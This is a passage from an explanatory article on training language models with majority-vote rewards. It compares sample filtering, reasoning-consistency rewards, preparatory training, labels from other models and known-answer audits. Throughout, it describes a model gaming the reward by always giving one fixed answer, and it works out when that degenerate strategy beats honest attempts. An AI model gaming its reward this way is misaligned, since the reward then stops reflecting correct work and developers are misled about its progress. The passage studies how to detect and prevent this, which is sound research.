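A developer could also skip questions on which the vote is close. Requiring the leading answer to have at least 60% of the samples would exclude the creased invoice, where the wrong total starts at 50%. But the filter would keep any error the model makes consistently. It would also discard many of the questions from which the model could learn most. In the simplest version of the update, if a share m of the samples match the label, the change towards that label is proportional to m(1 − m). This is 0.25 when half match, 0.09 when 90% do and zero when all do.

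Yang and colleagues filter individual samples instead. Before the vote, they remove low-confidence samples, which they identify from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They also reduce the influence of questions that produce very few different answers, to discourage the model from always giving the same one. For Qwen2.5-7B, their method raised average accuracy on the three tests from 51.6% to 53.8%. Training on true answers gave 78.7%, so the method closed only about 8% of the gap.

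Zhang and colleagues' method uses the reasoning as well as the final answer. It rewards samples whose intermediate steps consistently support their own final answer, so a model that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0 should get a lower reward. In their tests, this reward stayed accurate for longer than majority voting did. But final scores on MATH-500 were only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than with majority rewards, a difference of one or two problems.

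### Preparing the model first

Rahman and colleagues found that preparation before reinforcement learning can determine whether majority rewards work. Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority rewards after they trained it on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, with the reasoning written out. It improved more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on solutions without the reasoning didn't lead to this improvement, even after the extra mathematical text. The preparation still depends on known answers, because the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right result.

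### Labels from other models

Labels from other models make it harder for a model to earn reward by agreeing with itself. If the labels come from models that aren't being trained, a model that starts answering 0 to everything will no longer match them.

*LLMs as a Jury*, in which Liu used a panel of models to choose among one model's answers, also includes a training experiment. Training on labels based on agreement between models raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for labels from the model's own majority vote and 5.5 points for true answers. The one-point gap between cross-model labels and true answers is only five problems, which is too small to show that true answers are better.

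The advantage over the model's own majority is larger, but part of it may come from the other models' ability. If they are stronger than the model being trained, their labels will be more accurate even if their errors are no more independent. Errors that all the models share will still become labels, and the developer has to pay for the extra models' answers.

### Adding known answers

As a form of audit, the developer can also include some questions with known answers and, on those questions, reward the model only for correct answers. Suppose the model's samples match the majority 60% of the time and are right 50% of the time. If 10% of the questions have known answers, honest attempts get an average reward of 0.59, while always answering 0 gets 0.90 (assuming 0 is never right). Honest attempts get more only when over 44% of the questions have known answers. This threshold is close to the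 40% audit rate that pay-majority needed in the invoice example, for a similar reason.

This calculation compares only the final rewards. Training changes the model in small steps, so fewer known answers might be enough to keep the model from reaching the fixed answer.

A developer can use questions with known answers more cheaply by keeping them out of the training and regularly testing the model on them. With 100 such questions and a test every 50 updates, the developer would soon notice if a model that had been right half of the time began answering 0 to everything. The developer could then stop the training and return to an earlier saved version.
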